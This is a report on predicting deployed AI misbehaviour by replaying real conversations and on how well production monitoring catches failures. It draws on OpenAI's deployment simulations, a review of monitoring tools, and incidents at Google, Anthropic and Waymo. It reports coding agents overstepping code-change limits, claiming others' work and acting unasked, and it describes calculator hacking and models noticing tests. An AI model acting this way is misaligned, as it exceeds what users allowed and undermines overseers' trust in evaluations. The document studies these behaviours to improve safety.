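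The automated search for unknown misbehaviour has succeeded once. It found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, in a simulation of that release, but the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the search. For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations after release found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 answers, assuming the search detects anything that appears at least 10 times in 700,000 conversations.

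### Unfaithful environments and changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on openings from its own period of use:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / rate in the second run) × (rate in the second run / actual rate)

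The forecast and the second run use the same model and environment, so the first factor measures the effect of the changed conversations. The second run and the real deployment use the same kind of conversations, so the second factor measures the effect of the environment. Ötles and colleagues similarly split their hospital model's loss of accuracy into a part due to time and a part due to the pipeline.

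The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live system, and say they have since fixed it.

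Later results support this only in part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations came within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates in the typical category. However, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also compared the simulated rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, with those of GPT-5.5, and found two changes that were significant at the 10% level. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories, so one of the two changes could easily be chance.

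The age of the conversations also affects the forecast. The openings for GPT-5.4 came from conversations between 11 December and 31 January, but the researchers measured its real behaviour from 12 to 26 March, so even the newest opening was nearly six weeks old when measurement began. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's period of use than between successive models, although the reverse was true of the largest changes. Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that the most recent conversations would give better forecasts. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

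A small team may not have enough recent conversations to detect a small difference in rare errors. If the hospital's current drug assistant states a wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers and a candidate does so in 1.5 of every 1,000, a replay needs about 40,000 answers from each model for the difference to reach two standard errors. At 300 questions a day, that is 133 days of questions, some of them more than four months old. With a month of questions, the hospital could detect only a much larger difference.

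### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the result of each call depends on files and services that keep changing. Restoring all of them to their earlier state is often impossible. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore has a second language model write the replies that the tools would have given. To make them realistic, Williams and colleagues gave this simulator four kinds of help:

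- the recorded task, so that an identical call gets an identical reply
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of earlier calls and replies from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. Without any of this help, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

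A judge that does no better than chance may just be a poor judge, and this one was based on GPT-5.4, which also wrote the simulated replies. The more direct evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in real use. All the tasks came from OpenAI staff, and only from cases where a full copy of the code was available. A simulator is also likely to do worse when the new agent takes a very different path, because the recorded replies then help little.

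OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in such a replay, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways. It treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and took action when the user had only asked a question. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. In a later simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks, OpenAI found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

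These counts depend on the monitor that assigns the levels. OpenAI tested how well it detects unknown kinds of misbehaviour by removing one category at a time from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases in the removed categories at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they would probably miss many serious cases of a new kind. OpenAI is working on extra checks that send unusual cases from the lower levels to a person.

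### Simulated users

Replaying a whole conversation also requires a stand-in for the user. Kim and colleagues built a simulator for this from 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. For each session, a language model lists what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what prompted each request. After every turn, the simulator checks the new agent's work against this list and writes the next message in the user's style. For example, if the original user complained about an early commit, the simulator does so only if the new agent also commits early.

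To test whether the simulator adapts, Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two versions of an agent. One repeated the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other avoided them. With a good simulator, the second agent should look better because it needs fewer corrections to complete the work. The second agent did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23. With three other simulators, the difference was small enough to be chance. One of those could send only the user's recorded messages, and in 96% of its replays it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in.

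In 52% of its replays, the new simulator asked for work that the real user never requested. In a separate study, 16 programmers read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. The simulator bases its requests on the recording, so it cannot show what a user would ask for after an agent did something unexpected.

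The model that plays the user can affect the result as much as the model being tested. *FIGS* (2026) describes conversations in which a language model plays the user to test other models for flattery and related faults. When a stronger model played the user, the same assistant's rate of one failure rose from 17% to 42%, while its rate of flattery hardly changed. A hospital that compares two assistants this way should use the same simulated user for both, then repeat the comparison with a different simulated user.

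### Whether models can tell that it is a test

Language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues showed conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested or about the people overseeing it.

| | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
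| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in tests of alignment |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

This is probably the method's clearest advantage. The traditional tests were easy to recognise because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file with a telltale name. The comparison somewhat favours replay, though, because the table omits OpenAI's tests built from real conversations, which OpenAI says do not have this problem.

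The rates were somewhat lower in the replay than in real use. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspect they are being tested, and that a replay without simulated tools contains fewer of them. If that is right, a low rate could be partly due to the replay having fewer surprises.

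### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has the private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether outsiders could use public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When two models differed, the WildChat forecasts were right about which was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

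In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the study to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to detect that a new model misbehaves twice as often as the last. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error for deceptive behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

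WildChat is much weaker for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. In the six categories closest to agents' work, such as false claims about tools or about finished tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so they can't be expected to show how an agent behaves after a hundred tool calls. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use, so old conversations can reveal some new faults.

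### Replay and targeted tests

Replay is best for estimating how often ordinary problems will occur, including some that nobody thought to test for. It is a poor way to look for rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 of 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million.

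Targeted tests can cover rare but dangerous questions that a replay is likely to miss. Suppose nurses ask the drug assistant twice a year about a cancer drug that patients must take weekly, because a daily dose can kill. A replay of the last 30 days has a 15% chance of including such a question, but pharmacists can write 100 versions of it in an afternoon. If the candidate model recommends a daily dose in 5% of its answers, they have a 99% chance of seeing this error at least once.

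The log shows how often nurses ask the question, which the pharmacists' test cannot measure. At two questions a year and a 5% error rate, the model would give one dangerous answer every 10 years on average. The hospital may still decide that this is too often for an error that can kill. Combining a test with the log works for any rare situation that somebody can describe. Williams and colleagues similarly propose replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the uneven sample.

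Past conversations and the model's weights can't show how the model will behave in situations that don't exist yet. If the hospital decides to let its assistant order drugs as well as answer questions, no past conversation will contain an order. Only a targeted test can show how the assistant will handle orders before the hospital lets it place real ones.

Replaying past conversations and testing models in invented scenarios sometimes produce similar rankings. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the answers. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked those eleven almost identically (correlation 0.97). Perhaps everyday behaviour predicts behaviour under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll also consider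 the possibility that common faults, such as invented facts, account for much of Petri's overall score. The agreement would then be weak evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. They also note that their judge may favour OpenAI's models.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Almost all the evidence for deployment simulation comes from OpenAI, which built the models, the simulator and the graders, and measured the outcomes. No outside group appears to have published a replication. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the company's figures without checking them. In its favour, OpenAI registered its forecasts, published the failures and made corrections that weakened its case.

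The independent studies by Gonuguntla and by Kim and colleagues test other kinds of replay. They support stopping after one answer but do not show whether the forecasts are accurate. Outsiders can already run the WildChat replay on any model they can access. To check the resulting forecasts, they would need the real rates from the developer, preferably measured by an auditor who had received the forecasts before the release.

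## How well monitoring works in practice

A monitor is useful if it helps people prevent harm. To check that, a team has to know which failures the monitor caught, how long each alarm took, how many alarms were false, and how much harm staff prevented by acting.

### What a fair test would measure

Suppose the invented hospital reviews three years in which its early-warning model failed four times. For the last column, suppose also that staff repair each fault on the day they learn of it.

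| Failure | Extra misses per day | Monitor's alarm | Somebody else notices | Misses avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vital signs stop arriving | 3 | Day 0 | Day 1 | 3 |
| The laboratory feed replaces high lactates with normal values | 2 | Day 21 | Day 90 | 138 |
| A new treatment changes outcomes | 0.5 | Day 60 | Day 40 | 0 |
| A charting form breaks an input on the cancer ward | 0.3 | Never | Day 30 | 0 |

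The monitor raised an alarm in three of the four failures, but this 75% detection rate is a misleading measure of its benefit. Nurses noticed the effect of the new treatment 20 days before the alarm, and almost all of the benefit came from detecting the lactate fault.

That benefit is partly a guess, because once staff have repaired a fault, nobody can observe when a nurse or an audit would have found it. If the hospital's quarterly audit would have found the lactate fault on day 30 instead of day 90, the monitor saved 18 patients from being missed, not 138.

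If the monitor also gave ten false alarms, and staff went back to the paper-based score for a week after each one, the hospital would miss 0.8 more patients a day during those weeks, or 56 in total. The net benefit would fall from 141 patients to 85.

The hospital also has to count the failures that the monitor missed. To find them, Naveed and colleagues recommend having experts check a sample of the cases that raised no alarm. They also recommend tracking incidents after the alarm to see whether the response solved the problem, how long recovery took and whether the problem came back.

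Four failures are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. Catching three of the four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. A team can get more trials by replaying old incidents or deliberately introducing faults, including several at once.

### The evidence in 94 sources

Naveed and colleagues searched four academic databases, a preprint archive and the first 200 results from Google. They kept 60 of the 7,186 search results and found 34 more sources by following citations. The 94 sources include 37 academic publications and 39 websites for monitoring tools. The review includes only methods that practitioners had developed or used, or that came with evidence of real-world deployment, so it covers monitoring that people at least claim to use.

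Of the 94 sources, 78 present an approach or a tool. Their evaluations break down like this:

| Evaluation | Academic sources | Other sources | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, only claims about use in production | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Public dataset | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Private dataset | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| User study | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

Only nine of the 78 sources evaluated their monitoring in live production. The number is low largely because the sample includes many product websites. Eight of the 24 academic sources reported such an evaluation, compared with one of the other 54. A vendor may have tested its product without publishing an evaluation, but buyers then have no results to check. Some product pages instead advertise scale, which doesn't show how many failures the product caught. One vendor claims that more than 4,000 teams use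 its product, and another claims to have monitored over 10 billion predictions.

The evaluations, including the nine live ones, usually measured the accuracy of the model, the speed of the monitor and the quality of the data. Few sources measured effects on the monitor's users or on the business, so the nine live evaluations do not all show that monitoring prevents harm. The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites.

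Naveed and colleagues did not grade the quality of the sources in their review. They also excluded non-academic sources whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors, which may have left out some commercial products. Two of the researchers each extracted data from half the sources, so they may have classified similar cases differently.

Only two sources in the review monitor concept drift, while changes in inputs and predictions are among the most commonly monitored properties. This is expected because concept drift can't be detected without labels. But the figure probably exaggerates the gap, because the review counts predictive performance as a separate property, and a team that compares predictions with outcomes will notice many cases of concept drift even if it doesn't call them that.

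The review divides a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, agents, computing infrastructure, and the application that uses the output. No source covers all five, so none fully covers a system with agents. Eight sources each cover four layers, and one of them might cover every layer of the hospital's early-warning model, which has no agents.

Partial coverage makes it harder to find a fault's origin. Locating the cause among connected components is the most commonly reported difficulty, mentioned by 31 sources, but few offer direct support for it. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills come next, which 30 sources report and 10 address in part. By contrast, 9 sources report trouble telling drift from normal variation, and 18 offer help with it. I think this pattern arises because developers build what is easiest to automate.

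### Hospitals and the NIST workshops

Hardly anyone has measured how well monitoring works in hospitals. A 2024 scoping review by Andersen and colleagues, summarised by Naveed and colleagues, looked at methods for monitoring the performance of clinical AI and the reasons for choosing them. It found few empirical results and little practical guidance. This fits the interviews described at the start, in which hospital monitoring was mostly ad hoc. It also fits the case of the Epic sepsis model, where it took a separate research project to establish how many patients the model missed. The lack of evidence does not show that hospital monitors work badly.

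The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in April and May 2025 to ask practitioners what makes deployed AI systems hard to monitor. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on the workshops and on a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and effects on society.

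One participant asked whether commercial monitoring tools existed and added, "Has anyone assessed them?" Judging by the count of 78 sources, few such assessments have been published. Other participants complained that there were no trusted standards, that it was often unclear what to monitor, and that nobody had planned what to do once a monitor found an anomaly. They also said that drift and the lack of reliable true answers to compare outputs with made it hard to check whether a system still works.

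One participant expected only unhappy users to fill in automatic feedback forms. Another said that efforts to track AI incidents depended heavily on news coverage, and several saw little incentive for companies to report incidents themselves. If they are right, public incident collections are a poor basis for estimating how often monitoring fails, because they omit most of the failures that companies caught and did not publicize.

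Rao and colleagues collected opinions, mainly about generative AI, and did not test any monitors. Their list of problems is useful for finding out where practitioners struggle, but not for estimating how often each problem leads to a missed failure.

### A decade of outages at Google

Many failures of machine-learning systems are ordinary software failures. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of the largest and oldest continuously running machine-learning pipelines at Google. Most outages had causes that were not specific to machine learning and were more closely related to the work being spread over many machines. Chip Huyen's textbook *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022) reports that 60 of the 96 failures were not specific to machine learning, which leaves 36 (38%) that were.

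In slides for a reliability engineering conference, McGlohon (2021) lists common causes of failure, including poorly validated releases, overloaded servers or badly balanced traffic, and unexpected interactions between systems. Standard software monitoring can detect many of these, so a hospital should set it up before buying a drift detector.

However, the study is old and covers one pipeline at one company. It also counts only outages that somebody noticed and recorded, so a model that gets worse unnoticed for a year may never be included. Underwood (2021) says in *ML Outage Fable*, also a set of slides, that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents are therefore "detected first in public".

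### Three faults at Anthropic

That happened to Anthropic in August 2025. According to Anthropic, users began to complain about its Claude models early in the month, but the complaints looked like the normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation in late August, after they had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults:

| Fault | Began | First fix | Time |
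| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Models occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | About 10 days |

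The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but the company did not immediately connect the two.

According to the status notice quoted in Willison (2025), the error affected "a small percentage" of requests. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. A monitor that counts requests can miss this concentration of errors among some users.

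Anthropic's routine tests did not pick up the degradation. The company says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A general quality test would also have had difficulty detecting the routing error while it affected few requests. As a rough example, suppose the model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, average accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points, and the test needs 250,000 questions before that drop reaches two standard errors. With 16% misrouted, the drop is 3.2 points, and 625 questions are enough. A modest test on the live system might therefore have caught the problem in the last days of August, but probably not earlier.

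Automatic rules would have detected these errors far sooner. A program that compared the length of each request with the type of server that handled it could have reported the first misrouted request on 5 August. Another could have looked for Thai characters in answers to English questions. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Both rules are obvious in hindsight, but somebody would have had to think of them beforehand.

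Replaying prompts might have exposed the faulty routing if enough of them had been sent through the live system. Prompts sent straight to a correctly configured server would have bypassed the fault. Comparing platforms would also have been useful. Neither the odd characters nor the compiler bug affected customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services, so a difference between platforms would have pointed to Anthropic's own servers.

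The compiler bug was harder to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the cases they needed.

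A workaround had also hidden the bug for months. Anthropic added it in December 2024 for a similar problem with missing words, then removed it on 26 August, believing that it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed this separate bug. It makes sense to replay varied traffic with and without an old safeguard before removing it. Here the replay would have needed the right model configuration and the right number of requests processed together, because the bug appeared only in certain combinations.

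On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public status page for the incident, reported fixes for every fault and no ongoing problems, but the routing fix did not fully reach Google's cloud service until 16 September and Amazon's until 18 September. The routing error was rare on both services.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality checks on its production systems, but the Claude Code bug of March 2026 still got past its tests and reached users. The new checks were evidently not enough, though the bug was in a different part of the system and so doesn't prove that they were useless.

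### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Its vehicles must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed one driving around a stopped bus. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October after media reports.

Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded more cases. In November the school district told Waymo that the company's vehicles had illegally passed stopped buses 19 times since the school year began in August. Five of these incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo issued a recall in December to cover a software fix, and the district reported further incidents after that.

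The problem lasted for months. Outsiders raised the alarm publicly, though Waymo's own monitoring may have detected some of the incidents earlier. This kind of error calls for a single-case trigger, since a child may be crossing the road in front of the bus. But a trigger that relies on the car recognising the stop sign fails whenever the car misses the sign. The cameras on the buses were useful because they did not depend on the car's recognition.

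Replay looks more promising here than it did for Anthropic. A company with recorded sensor data can search its old drives for every encounter with a stopped bus, have people label them, and run the updated software on each one. The recording stops being realistic soon after the new software brakes where the old version drove on, but by then the result is known. Passing the known cases is still weak evidence. By the rule of three, Waymo would need 3,000 varied encounters without a violation to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, far more than the 19 recorded failures provide.

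### A failure that monitoring caught first

An automatic alert is sometimes the first sign of a problem. Google's blog post *Monitoring Feature Attributions* (2021), one of the 94 sources in the review, describes a model that recommends content to a very large number of users. In October 2019, an engineer received an automatic alert that one of the model's inputs had suddenly become less important to its predictions. The change coincided with a large drop in accuracy. The monitor tracked how much each input contributed to the predictions, which a team can compute without waiting for labels.

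The post appeared on the blog of Google's cloud business, which sells a monitoring service, so it is not a neutral example. Anthropic's account contains a more modest case. During the investigation, the company observed the compiler bug in its Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change there on 4 September. Only later did it notice users' complaints about the same kind of problem in another model, Opus 3, and it reversed the change there on 12 September.

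These cases can't show how often monitors detect failures before users do. Companies publish accounts of failures that are already public and of successes that help sell a product, while most other incidents stay in internal records. The hospital can measure how often its own model's monitors detect failures first by logging when each failure began, who or what noticed it first, and when staff contained it.
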